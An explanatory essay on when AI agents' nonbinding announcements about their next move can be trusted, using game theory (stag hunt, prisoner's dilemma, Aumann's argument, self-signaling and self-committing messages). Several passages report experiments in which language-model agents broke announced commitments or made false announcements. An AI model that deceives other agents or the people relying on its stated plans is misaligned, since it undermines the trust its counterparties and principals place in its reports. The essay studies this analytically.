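# When to trust what AI agents announce about their next move

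## Announcements between agents and the games they precede

An announcement is a message in which an agent states, before anyone acts, which action it will take. People often make announcements, and so do language-model agents, which are large language models that receive a goal and messages from others and then choose actions. Economists have studied since the 1980s when a listener should believe such messages, and the question now matters in practice for software because agents from different companies deal with each other directly. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other, read each other's capabilities from a published "agent card" and hand over tasks. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), over 150 organizations back the standard, and it already runs in supply chains and financial services.

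Suppose two haulage companies each use an agent to book their trucks. A customer offers a large contract that needs both fleets, and each agent must decide tonight whether to commit its trucks, without seeing what the other decides. If both commit, both earn well. If only one commits, its trucks stand idle and earn nothing. An agent that holds its trucks back can always hire them out on the ordinary day market for a decent income, and for slightly more if the other company's trucks are missing from that market. An hour before the deadline, one agent writes to the other, "I will commit," but the message isn't binding.

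After the announcement, the second agent may know the first agent's plan, or it may know only that the first agent wants it to commit, which it could have worked out without any message. To tell which, we need to look at what each agent stands to gain, and game theory has a simple way to write that down.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of a list of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A game with two players and two actions apiece fits into a small table. The table below describes the two hauliers. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

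| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

This is Aumann's stag hunt, named after the mathematician Robert Aumann, who discussed it in 1990. In the story behind the name, two hunters must work together to bring down a stag, but either can catch hares alone. A hunter who goes after hares while the other waits for the stag gets all the hares, which is why the payoff is 8 instead of 7. Committing the trucks corresponds to hunting stag, and holding them back corresponds to hunting hare.

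A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what the other player does. Against a stag hunter the best response is stag, since 9 beats 8. Against a hare hunter it is hare, since 7 beats 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the other's, so that nobody gains by changing course alone. Aumann's stag hunt has two such combinations, both players hunting stag and both hunting hare. (It also has a third, in which each player randomizes and hunts stag with probability 7/8. That number will come up again.)

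The definition doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, or whether they will reach one at all. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, point out that without communication all four cells of the table are compatible with rational play. A rational hunter may wait for the stag, mistakenly believing that the other hunter is waiting too. Each player knows the payoffs but not what the other will do, and a message seems like the obvious way to tell them.

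### Cheap talk and babbling

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the term "cheap talk" for costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect what the listener believes. "I will commit" is such a message. Sending it is free and the haulier faces no penalty for doing otherwise, so the numbers in the table don't change. The other agent also cannot check the message before the deadline.

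Cheap talk can have large consequences because the listener may act on it. Farrell and Rabin consider the common view that cheap talk must be meaningless a confusion. A misinformed listener makes mistakes, and when the two players have similar interests, those mistakes hurt the speaker too. Even a speaker who lies whenever it is useful will therefore sometimes have reason to tell the truth.

Talk can always fail completely, however. Suppose that the second haulier's agent ignores messages. The first agent then gains nothing by choosing its message carefully, and might as well send "I will commit", "I will hold back" or anything else, whatever its plan. Messages that bear no relation to the plan carry no information about it, so the second agent is right to ignore them. Neither agent can do better by changing its behavior alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which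 messages come first and actions second. Game theorists call it the babbling equilibrium, and it exists in every game with cheap talk. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, note that a round of talk before a stag hunt removes none of the original equilibria, so two hunters who can talk may still both end up with hares.

Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd as a prediction in some cases. In their example, an employer wants to give an applicant the demanding job if her ability is high and the easy job if it is low, and the applicant wants the same. She has no reason to lie and both sides speak English, so an employer who treated "my ability is high" as noise would be misunderstanding her for no reason. Farrell and Rabin think real listeners start from the literal meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

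That account relies on a shared understanding of what messages are for, which is less certain among software agents. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let mixed groups of models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic make announcements over ten rounds of play. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and persisted to the last.

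### Three more tables

The payoffs determine whether players can do better than babbling. The next table shows another stag hunt, from a 1992 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, which looks much like Aumann's.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1000, 1000 | 0, 800 |
| **Hare** | 800, 0 | 800, 800 |

In this game, hunting hare earns 800 whatever the other player does. In the haulage case, this would mean a day market so large that the other company's trucks don't affect prices. An agent that intends to hold back then has no reason to care what the other agent does. In Aumann's table it does care, because it earns 8 when the other commits and only 7 when the other holds back. Aumann concluded from this that a promise to hunt stag in his game conveys no information.

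In the prisoner's dilemma the trouble lies elsewhere. Farrell and Rabin present it as a choice of effort in a joint enterprise.

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Low effort earns a player one point more than high effort, whatever the other player does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose low effort, although both would prefer the 7 points each would get if both chose high effort. Announcing high effort does not help, because the sender would still do better with low effort, and so would a receiver who believed the announcement.

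This conclusion holds only if the payoffs include everything the players care about. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, warns in a footnote that if the payoffs are merely money, a rational player may well cooperate out of concern for the other's income. Farrell and Rabin suspect that people who play the dilemma for moderate stakes often want to cooperate if the other player does, which makes it a coordination game. The same caution seems right for language-model agents, because the payoff table in an agent's instructions shows what its designers asked it to pursue, which may not be everything that drives its choices.

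The fourth table shows the battle of the sexes, in which a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart but disagree about where to go.

| | Opera | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Fight** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Two hauliers who have both decided to take the contract, but who each want to load at their own depot, face the same problem. If only one can send a message, it should settle the matter in the sender's favor. Once the receiver expects the sender at a certain depot, the receiver's best response is to go there too, and the sender has no motive to name one depot and drive to another. If both send messages at once, each may name its own depot, which leaves the choice unsettled. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping aside in the same direction. The difficulty is that the players disagree over which equilibrium to choose,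 not that they distrust each other, and talk can turn into haggling.

### Two ways to rank equilibria, and the trust threshold

In a stag hunt, both players prefer the stag equilibrium, which gives each of them 9, to the hare equilibrium, which gives each 7. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff dominant because it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. It is also fragile, because a hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so gives both actions a probability of one half, can expect 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare. An equilibrium is risk dominant if its action is the better choice under these even odds. The hare equilibrium is risk dominant in both Aumann's stag hunt and Cooper and colleagues' version.

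John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced payoff dominance and risk dominance in 1988, gave priority to payoff dominance. Charness (2000) recounts in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that Aumann's argument later persuaded Harsanyi to rely on risk dominance alone. Much earlier, the economist Thomas Schelling had considered two generals who each prefer peace but would rather be ready for war if the other is preparing for it. He thought peace was the more plausible outcome, but that a little nervousness about the other side's intentions could be contagious enough to destroy it.

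Even odds are an arbitrary place to stand, though. A player who has just received a message wants to know how confident it must be that the other will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. Write SS, SH, HS and HH for a player's own payoffs, where the first letter is the player's own action and the second the other's, and let p be the probability that the other hunts stag. Then

- stag pays, on average, p × SS + (1 − p) × SH;
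- hare pays, on average, p × HS + (1 − p) × HH.

Stag is at least as good as hare when p × (SS − HS) is at least (1 − p) × (HH − SH). Solving for p gives the lowest probability at which this is true, the trust threshold:

p* = (HH − SH) / [(SS − HS) + (HH − SH)]

For Aumann's stag hunt, the threshold is (7 − 0) / [(9 − 8) + (7 − 0)], or 7/8. A player who hunts stag instead of hare gains 1 point if the other player also hunts stag and loses 7 otherwise, so stag is worth hunting only if the other player is at least seven times as likely to hunt stag as not. In Cooper and colleagues' game, the player risks 800 to gain 200, so the threshold is 0.8. For Schelling's generals, with the Nobel paper's payoffs, it is 2/3. The prisoner's dilemma has no threshold, because high effort loses a point whatever the other player does.

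The threshold can move a good deal while the stag equilibrium stays as attractive as ever. Charness used three stag hunts in which both players earn 90 from the stag and 70 from hares, and a hare hunter facing a stag hunter earns 80. Only the payoff of the stag hunter left alone differs, at 50, 10 or 0. The thresholds are 2/3, 6/7 and 7/8. (Charness prints 5/6 for the middle game, but his payoffs give 6/7.)

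Hare is risk dominant whenever the threshold lies above one half, but that cut-off is too crude to forecast what people do. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier experiments in which 970 subjects played stag hunts without messages. In games with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, the share of subjects hunting stag in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%. More people hunted stag when the threshold was lower, but games with the same threshold could also turn out very differently. (The paper uses the "basin of attraction" of stag, which is 1 − p*, instead of the threshold.) In Clark and colleagues' sessions without messages, pairs caught the stag together 2% of the time in Cooper and colleagues' game and 5.5% of the time in a version of Aumann's with a threshold of 7/8.

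So the threshold is how much trust a player needs, regardless of how much the player has. An announcement doesn't change the threshold. If it works at all, it works by raising the receiver's estimate of p above it.

### Plan, action and response

Asking whether the haulier's "I will commit" was trustworthy combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the message reveals the sender's plan, whether the sender carries out that plan, and whether the receiver responds well.

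Shi and colleagues designed their experiment to separate plans from actions. In each round, every agent wrote down a private plan, made a public announcement, and chose its action after reading all the others' announcements. One agent might plan to hold back, falsely announce that it will commit, and then hold back as planned. Another might honestly plan and announce that it will commit, but hold back after reading something that worries it. Both have engaged in commitment breaking, which means taking an action other than the one announced, whatever the reason. Someone who saw only the announcements and actions could not tell the two agents apart. An agent may even plan to hold back, lie that it will commit, and then commit after all because the other agent seems convinced, which makes its announcement come true. The written plans are also imperfect evidence, because the model generated them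 and, as Shi and colleagues caution, they may not reflect the computation behind the final choice.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that language-model agents departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios. But the experimenters had assigned those announcements, so the messages did not reflect any plan the agents had made.

The receiver's best response depends on the payoffs as well as on the sender. Suppose past records show that 85% of the agents that announced "I will commit" went on to commit, and that the second haulier has no other information. In Cooper and colleagues' game, where the threshold is 80%, the haulier's agent should commit. In Aumann's game it should hold back, even though the sender will most likely keep its word, because committing would earn it 7.65 on average and holding back would earn it 7.85.

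## Which payoffs make an announcement informative

Most receivers have no record of how often past senders kept their word. They can still work out what a sender would gain if they believed it. Farrell and Rabin show how with two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat out together. Their town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railroad station, and Susan tells Roberto that she is off to Eatery 2. Before he drives there, Roberto can ask himself three questions:

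- If Susan is going to Eatery 2, does she want him to know?
- If she is going somewhere else, could she still want him to expect her at Eatery 2?
- If she thinks she has convinced him, does she have a reason to go there?

The answers are yes, no and yes, so Roberto can safely believe Susan. The first two answers make her announcement self-signaling, because she wants him to believe it only if it is true. The last answer makes it self-committing, because she would want to carry it out if he believed it.

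Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, put both ideas into symbols. Write u(a, b) for the sender's payoff when the sender takes action a and the receiver takes action b, and R(a) for the receiver's best response to a. Then

- an announcement of a is self-committing if u(a, R(a)) > u(a′, R(a)) for every other action a′ the sender could take;
- a game is self-signaling for the sender if u(a, R(a)) > u(a, b) for every action a and every b other than R(a).

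We check for self-commitment by holding the receiver's action fixed and varying the sender's, which is the same as checking whether a and R(a) form a Nash equilibrium. For self-signaling, we instead hold the sender's action fixed and vary the receiver's, to see what a sender with a given plan would like the receiver to do. Baliga and Morris define self-signaling for the whole game because whether a sender wants one message believed depends on how the receiver would interpret the others. They call this a very strong property.

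In a stag hunt, "I will hunt stag" is self-committing if SS > HS, where HS is the speaker's payoff from hunting hare while the other player hunts stag. The game is self-signaling if SS > SH and HH > HS. The first of these always holds, because a stag hunter always wants the other player to hunt stag too, so whether the game is self-signaling depends on whether a hare hunter would rather the other player hunt hare or stag.

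### Both tests on the four games

In the table below, the sender is the player who chooses the row.

| Game and announcement | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann's stag hunt, "stag" | Yes. If the receiver hunts stag, stag pays 9 and hare pays 8. | No. A hare hunter earns 8 if the receiver hunts stag and 7 if not. |
| Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt, "stag" | Yes. If the receiver hunts stag, stag pays 1000 and hare pays 800. | Borderline. A hare hunter earns 800 either way. |
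| Prisoner's dilemma, "high effort" | No. Low effort pays 1 more whatever the receiver does. | No. A low-effort sender earns 8 if the receiver makes a high effort and 6 if not. |
| Battle of the sexes, "opera" | Yes. If the receiver goes to the opera, joining pays 2 and going to the fight pays 0. | Yes. A sender bound for the fight earns 1 with company and 0 alone. |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the announcement "I will make a low effort" would be believable but useless, since both players expect low effort anyway.

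The tie in Cooper and colleagues' game is harder to classify. A hare hunter neither gains nor loses by making a false promise, so we can't predict its announcement from the payoffs. Even a slight dislike of lying would keep it honest. Baliga and Morris avoid such ties by assuming that no two outcomes give a player the same payoff.

A stag hunt can also pass both tests outright. In *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, McDaniel (2011) used two stag hunts in which firms decide whether to enter a market, and staying out is the cooperative choice. Both firms earn 4 if both stay out and 2 if both enter, and a firm that stays out alone earns 0. The games differ only in whether a firm that enters alone earns 3 or 1. When it earns 3, a firm that plans to enter wants its rival to stay out, and will say whatever achieves that. When it earns 1, a firm that plans to enter prefers its rival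 to enter too, so it has no reason to promise falsely that it will stay out. For the two hauliers, the second game would correspond to a day market that customers visit only when plenty of trucks are on offer, so an agent that meant to hold back would want the other to hold back too.

Aumann's pattern seems more common in business. Baliga and Morris give the example of a bank depositor, who wants the other depositors to leave their money in the bank whether or not he is about to withdraw his own. Farrell and Rabin describe a firm proposing to its rival that both cut output. If each firm will keep output low as long as the other does, then following through can be an equilibrium and the proposal is self-committing. But it isn't self-signaling, because the proposing firm profits from its rival's restraint for at least one period even if it doesn't intend to cut its own output.

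### Aumann's argument

Robert Aumann drew his conclusion about such games in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). For his stag hunt, the argument goes as follows.

1. A sender that plans to hunt stag wants the receiver to hunt stag, since it then earns 9 instead of 0.
2. A sender that plans to hunt hare also wants the receiver to hunt stag, since it then earns 8 instead of 7.
3. If announcing stag makes the receiver even slightly more likely to hunt stag, both kinds of sender will announce stag.
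4. The receiver therefore hears the same announcement whatever the sender plans, and learns nothing about the plan from it.

Clark and colleagues imagine the receiver thinking, "He would say that anyway." Crawford (2017) generalizes this point in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, arguing that a cheap-talk message conveys that the sender prefers the response it expects to any other it could bring about. In Aumann's stag hunt, every sender that announces stag has this preference.

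The key premise is the hare hunter's strict preference in step 2. Its size hardly matters, because sending the message does not reduce the hare hunter's payoff and any gain is a reason to send it. The argument would still hold if a hare hunter earned 7.01 instead of 8 when the receiver hunted stag, but it would fail at step 2 if the hare hunter earned exactly 7. This is why Clark and colleagues say that the argument does not apply to Cooper and colleagues' game.

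A believed promise of stag could bring the sender 9, but a sender without any malice may still plan to hunt hare if it doubts that the receiver will believe it. Baliga and Morris describe a sender that expects the receiver to ignore messages and play safe, but thinks there is some chance that the receiver will believe it. Such a sender should hunt hare, because the receiver probably will too. It should also announce stag, because that does it no harm and may bring it an extra point.

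The argument assumes that the sender settles on a plan before choosing its message. Farrell and Rabin grant that the argument has force, but they suspect that talk will still do a good deal to get the hunters to hunt stag.

### How much more often stag hunters must announce stag

Aumann's conclusion is all or nothing, but real senders may differ in how readily they lie. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a plan once a message has been heard, so it shows how large the difference between honest and dishonest senders has to be.

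The receiver needs a starting estimate. When Charness had people play his three stag hunts without messages, they hunted stag 40%, 35% and 29% of the time. Suppose, then, that before any message arrives the receiver gives a probability of 0.35 that the sender will hunt stag. Let s be the share of stag hunters that announce stag, and h the share of hare hunters that do. After hearing the announcement, the receiver should believe that the sender will hunt stag with probability

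0.35 × s / (0.35 × s + 0.65 × h)

If both kinds of sender announce stag equally often, s and h are equal and cancel out. The probability is then 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65) = 0.35, the same as before the announcement. This is Aumann's conclusion, and it holds whether all senders announce stag or only half of each kind do.

The trust threshold of 7/8 in Aumann's game corresponds to odds of 7, where the odds are the probability that the sender will hunt stag divided by the probability that it will not. The receiver starts with odds of 0.35/0.65, and the announcement multiplies them by s/h, so the receiver should trust it when

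(0.35 / 0.65) × (s / h) ≥ 7

s / h ≥ 7 × 0.65 / 0.35 = 13

The likelihood ratio, s/h, has to be at least 13 here. Out of 1,000 senders, 350 will hunt stag and 650 will hunt hare. If all 350 stag hunters announce stag, no more than 50 of the hare hunters may do the same, because stag hunters must make up at least 7/8 of those who announce stag. So at least twelve out of thirteen hare hunters would have to refrain from announcing stag, even though doing so could earn them more and carries no penalty.

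For any stag hunt, the likelihood ratio an announcement needs is

[(HH − SH) / (SS − HS)] × [(1 − prior) / prior]

where the prior is the receiver's starting probability that the sender will hunt stag. The first factor compares what the receiver loses by trusting a hare hunter with what it gains by trusting a stag hunter. The second measures how doubtful the receiver was to begin with. With a prior of 0.29, which is what Charness observed in the version of his game with a threshold of 7/8, the required ratio rises to about 17. With even odds at the start it falls to 7. In Cooper and colleagues' game, a prior of 0.35 calls for a ratio of about 7.4.

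An announcement can therefore be informative and still not worth acting on. If stag hunters announce stag twice as often as hare hunters, the announcement raises the receiver's estimate from 0.35 to 0.52, still far below 7/8.

### Why "I will hunt hare" is believable

In the same game, a receiver has good reason to believe a sender that announces hare. A receiver that believes the announcement will hunt hare too, so a sender that planned to hunt stag would earn 0 instead of 9. A hare hunter also loses by announcing hare, but only one point, earning 7 instead of 8. Senders that announce hare anyway, out of honesty or carelessness, are much more likely to be hare hunters. If 10% of hare hunters and 1% of stag hunters announced hare, the receiver's estimate of the probability that the sender will hunt stag would fall from 0.35 to 0.05.

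The announcement is also self-committing. As Schlag and Vida (2015), in *Believing when Credible*, point out, a receiver who believes it will hunt hare, and the sender's own best response is then to hunt hare as announced. (In Charness's experiment, 11 of the 15 senders who announced hare went on to hunt it.)

Wolitzky (2024) describes a similar case in *Lecture 4*, where senders want to appear better than they are. If everyone knows that a sender tends to exaggerate its quality, it seems natural that it can credibly admit to having the lowest quality. For the hauliers, "I will hold back" is more credible than "I will commit", although the two messages are equally easy to send.

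### When the sender's payoffs are private

In Aumann's game both players know the whole payoff table, and game theory alone doesn't determine how many senders plan to hunt hare. Baliga and Morris avoid this problem by giving some senders a reason to defect that the receiver can't see. They can then ask, without extra assumptions about how people interpret language, whether the game has any equilibrium in which messages convey information.

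In the main example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs a firm 90 and returns 100 only if the other firm also invests. Each firm also receives an amount x, the spillover, whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. The spillover may be positive, as when one firm's investment raises demand in the local economy, or negative, as when one firm's new software causes trouble for its partner.

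| | Invest | Don't invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 10 + x, 10 + x | −90, x |
| **Don't invest** | x, −90 | 0, 0 |

A firm that invests instead of holding back gains 10 if the other firm invests and loses 90 if it doesn't, so the trust threshold is 0.9. The spillover does not affect the threshold because a firm receives it whether it invests or holds back.

Now suppose that the first firm's cost is 90 with probability 0.8 and 110 with probability 0.2, and that only the first firm knows which. If its cost is 110, it loses money by investing even if the other firm also invests, so it never does. The second firm, whose cost is known to be 90, therefore expects the first to invest with probability at most 0.8. This is below the threshold, so the second firm would lose at least 10 on average by investing. Without messages, neither firm invests in any equilibrium, although both would profit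 from investing together whenever the first firm's cost is 90.

If the first firm announces its cost before the firms choose whether to invest, the sign of x determines whether the announcement is informative. When x is −1, a high-cost firm has no reason to pretend that its cost is low, because it earns −1 if the second firm invests and 0 otherwise. A low-cost firm earns 9 by telling the truth and getting joint investment. Truthful announcements are therefore an equilibrium, and both firms invest whenever the first firm's cost is low.

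If x is 1, a high-cost firm earns 1 when the second firm invests and 0 when it does not, so it will also claim to have a low cost. The second firm then can't believe the claim, and no equilibrium has any investment. Joint investment now pays each firm 11 instead of 9, but the same change in x that raises this payoff prevents the firms from reaching it by talking. Whether communication can work depends only on the spillover to the high-cost firm, so it could still work if x were negative for that firm alone.

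Baliga and Morris prove a general version of this negative result. Suppose the receiver has two actions, and every type of sender prefers the same one of them, whatever the sender itself does. If one message made the receiver more likely to take that action than another message did, any sender using the second message could do better by sending the first and keeping its own action unchanged. So in equilibrium, all the messages that senders use must lead to the same behavior by the receiver, and the players could have reached the same outcome without communicating.

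The proof covers games in which only the sender has private information, that information concerns only the sender's own payoffs, and the receiver has two actions. Baliga and Morris found these limits hard to relax. When the receiver has three actions, senders can convey some information even if they all rank the three in the same order, though Baliga and Morris describe such communication as very fragile.

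Communication can also be informative when both firms have private costs and both send messages. In one example x is 1, and each firm's cost is 10 with probability 1/2, 90 with probability 1/3 and 110 with probability 1/6. Without messages, a firm with a cost of 90 never invests, because it needs to be 90% sure that the other firm will invest, and at least one firm in six never will. With messages, there is an equilibrium in which firms with a cost of 90 send one message and all others send a second. If both firms send the first message, each is certain the other will invest, so both do. Firms with a cost of 110 care only about whether their partner invests. They send the second message because it gives them a one-half chance of that, while the first would give them only a one-third chance. The messages therefore separate the firms that need 90% certainty from the rest, even though every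 firm wants its partner to invest.

Self-signaling is not quite enough for full honesty either. If x were −11, a low-cost firm would lose 1 from joint investment and would rather that neither firm invested, so it would pretend to have a high cost. To be honest, the sender must also prefer the outcome that telling the truth leads to.

A receiver's uncertainty about the payoffs can stop an announcement from being self-signaling. In McDaniel's games, the sender knows whether the firms are playing a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but the receiver does not. Even with the version of the stag hunt in which a promise to stay out would be self-signaling if the receiver knew the game, the promise no longer is, because a sender in the prisoner's dilemma would also want the receiver to believe it.

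### Partly shared interests, and facts versus plans

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied senders whose interests partly match the receiver's. In their model the sender knows a fact, such as a number on a scale, and sends a message about it, and only the receiver then acts. They showed that in equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only which of several intervals the number lies in. The closer the two players' preferences are, the more the receiver can learn, provided that they settle on the most informative equilibrium. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, and the theorem stands.)

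Suppose one haulier's agent knows what share of its fleet is free next week, and any share is equally likely. A second haulier's agent decides how much of that fleet to book and wants to book exactly the free share. The first agent wants the booking to be 10 percentage points higher, because it can hire extra trucks and keep a margin. The second agent can't rely on the first to report the exact share, since with half its fleet free the first would report 60%. If the second agent learned to subtract 10 points, the first would add 20.

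Vague reports can be informative. If the sender says only whether the free share is below or above 30%, the receiver books the middle of the reported range, 15% or 65%. A sender with exactly 30% free wants a booking of 40%, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent. With less free, it prefers 15%, because 65% is too far above what it wants. With more free, it prefers 65%, so it always reports the right range. If both agents' losses grow with the square of the error, as in the version Wolitzky works through, this sender can convey at most two ranges. A sender that wanted only 1 point more than the receiver could convey up to seven, and one that wanted at least 25 points more could convey nothing.

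This partial honesty depends on the sender sometimes preferring the lower booking. In Aumann's stag hunt, the sender never prefers that the receiver hunt hare, so a vaguer announcement would not help. A haulier's agent may therefore be fairly reliable about how many trucks it has free but unreliable about whether it will commit them.

Facts and plans also differ because the receiver's belief can give the sender a reason to carry out a plan but cannot change a fact. Roberto's question, whether Susan would have a reason to go to Eatery 2 if he believed her, therefore applies only to plans. An applicant does not become more able because an employer believes she is, and a haulier with 30% of its fleet free does not gain trucks by reporting more. But a hunter who thinks the other hunter believes its promise of stag has a reason to keep it, since it would get 9 by keeping the promise and 8 by breaking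 it. Schlag and Vida accordingly separate talk about future actions from talk about actions already taken. A hunter who says "I have chosen stag" after choosing in secret is reporting a fact that no belief can change. They find that such a report carries no information in Aumann's stag hunt, whereas an announcement made before the choice can be credible.

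## Why an announcement can work even when a liar would make it too

Aumann treats the sender's plan as fixed and asks what the message reveals about it. But a sender may still be undecided when it speaks, and its plan can then depend on how it expects the receiver to react. If it is sure that the receiver will believe its promise to hunt stag, it does best to keep the promise. The announcement then comes true, even though a sender that had already decided to hunt hare would have said the same thing.

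Farrell and Rabin introduced the term "self-committing" to stress that talk can change a sender's incentives by changing what it expects the receiver to do. But the sender has to be very confident that the receiver will hunt stag, because the trust threshold of 7/8 applies to both of them. A sender that thinks the receiver will hunt stag with probability 0.8 expects 7.8 points from hunting hare and 7.2 from hunting stag. It will therefore announce stag and then hunt hare, so a receiver would be right to ignore the announcement.

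Aumann considered players who decide after they talk. In a passage quoted by Demichelis and Weibull (2008) in *Language, meaning and games*, Alice and Bob agree to hunt stag, then separate to make their choices. Alice is cautious and would have hunted hare without the agreement. She begins to wonder whether Bob trusts her. If he doesn't, he will hunt hare, but he would still have agreed because he would want her to hunt stag. She concludes that she has learned nothing from his agreement, and hunts hare.

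Alice's reasoning is correct given her doubt about Bob, but she would have been just as correct to hunt stag if she had been confident that Bob trusted her. A reply to Aumann therefore has to explain why the players would start out confident enough to hunt stag.

### Speaking before or after the move

Joseph Farrell thought Aumann's argument depended on when the sender speaks. He knew of Aumann's example from private communication and responded to it in 1988, two years before Aumann's paper appeared. According to Schlag and Vida's *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria* (2013), Farrell accepted the argument for a sender that has already moved when it speaks. But he argued that if the sender speaks before moving, communication will lead both players to hunt stag.

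To see why timing could matter, consider what a sender earns in Aumann's game if the receiver believes its message.

| Message | Sender's action | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| "Stag" | Stag | 9 |
| "Stag" | Hare | 8 |
| "Hare" | Hare | 7 |
| "Hare" | Stag | 0 |

A sender that has not moved yet can choose any row, and it does best in one where its announcement is true. If it has already hunted hare, it can choose only between the second and third rows, and it does better by lying.

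Schlag and Vida build this difference into a formal model. The sender first chooses a "language", a set of messages that divides up its possible actions. In the stag hunt, it can use separate messages for "stag" and "hare", or a single message, "stag or hare", that reveals nothing. A language is credible if, in some equilibrium, all its messages would be true and the receiver would believe them, including those the sender doesn't end up sending. Schlag and Vida then assume that the receiver believes any message from a credible language.

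When the sender speaks before moving, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. "Stag" and "hare" are both self-committing, so either message would be true if the receiver believed it.
2. The language with separate messages is therefore credible, and the sender can secure 9 by choosing it and announcing stag.
3. No equilibrium can give the sender less than 9, so both players hunt stag in every equilibrium.

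If both players know that the sender could have credibly announced stag, the receiver can expect the sender to play stag even if the sender stays vague.

When the sender moves first, the reasoning fails at step 1. A sender that has secretly hunted hare would say "stag", so the language with separate messages isn't credible. Only the uninformative language remains, and all three equilibria of the stag hunt survive. Both players may still hunt stag, but the message doesn't make that more likely.

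This result depends heavily on the assumption that the receiver believes whatever it can. Assuming only that messages make some difference to what the players do would not be enough. Schlag and Vida show this with an equilibrium in which both players randomize after one message, each hunting stag with probability 7/8, and both hunt hare after the other. The sender prefers the first message, which is worth 7.875 on average. The messages affect what the players do, but after the first message one player sometimes hunts stag while the other hunts hare.

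Speaking first does not help in every game either. In the next table, the sender chooses the row and both players receive the number shown, so their interests are identical.

| | L | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| **M** | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 4 | −2 | 3 |

The announcement "T" is self-committing and would give both players 5. But a credible language also needs a believable way to announce something else, and there is none. If the receiver believes "M", it plays R, and the sender then prefers B. If it believes "B", it plays L, and the sender then prefers T. The sender plays T with some probability in every equilibrium, so no message that rules out T can be credible. Communication therefore does not eliminate two bad equilibria, worth less than 1 point each. If the sender moves before it talks, it has no reason to lie about what it has done, and talk secures the 5 points.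 It seems odd that a receiver should doubt "T" because "M" would be unbelievable. In the 2013 version of their paper, Schlag and Vida find that a looser definition of credibility restores the good outcome.

### A small dislike of lying

So far, we have assumed that senders lie whenever they gain by it. Suppose instead that lying causes the sender some discomfort, measured in points. A hare hunter in Aumann's game gains at most 1 point by announcing stag, so discomfort of more than 1 point is enough to prevent the lie. Less is needed if the receiver is skeptical. For example, if the announcement would raise the probability that the receiver hunts stag from 0.2 to 0.6, the hare hunter would gain only 0.4 points on average by lying.

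Experiments suggest that many people have such a dislike. Demichelis and Weibull cite a 2005 study by Uri Gneezy, who found that the average person prefers not to lie when the lie brings a small gain and does the other person great harm. A lie in Aumann's game is of this kind, since the liar gains 1 point and a receiver who believes the lie loses 7. However, they also cite a reanalysis of Gneezy's data, which could not reject the hypothesis that some people never lie and others lie whenever they benefit. If that hypothesis is true, the receiver can rely on the announcement only if at least twelve in thirteen hare hunters are people who never lie.

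Demichelis and Weibull need only a tiny penalty for lying. Suppose that everyone announces stag, ignores what others announce and hunts hare. Everyone earns 7, and this is an equilibrium if lying carries no penalty. If a false announcement loses a hunter 0.001 points, this is no longer an equilibrium, because a hunter who honestly announces hare earns 7 instead of 6.999. Demichelis and Weibull make the penalty smaller still by assuming that players care about honesty only when two strategies earn them exactly the same payoff.

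This rules out everyone making false promises, but everyone could still honestly announce hare and hunt it. Demichelis and Weibull explain how players get from there to the stag by imagining a large population whose members repeatedly meet in pairs, exchange messages and play the game. More successful strategies become more common. Players can announce stag, announce hare or say that they promise nothing.

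1. Suppose that players regularly used every message. Saying "I promise nothing" is never a lie, so players would use the other messages only if those were always true as well. But then a player who announced stag would hunt stag even after hearing "hare", which is a mistake. So at least one message must go unused.
2. In a population that hunts hare, a few newcomers can use this message as a secret handshake. They hunt stag with anyone who sends it and hare with everyone else.
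3. The newcomers earn 7 when they meet the others and 9 when they meet each other, so their strategy spreads.

Demichelis and Weibull prove that stag hunting is the only outcome that is stable against such newcomers. The proof doesn't guarantee honesty, though. In one of their equilibria, everyone announces hare and then hunts stag, because they all understand "hare" to mean stag. Anyone who honestly announces stag confuses the others, who respond by hunting hare. The argument also relies on a long history of play, which two hauliers' agents don't have when they first deal with each other.

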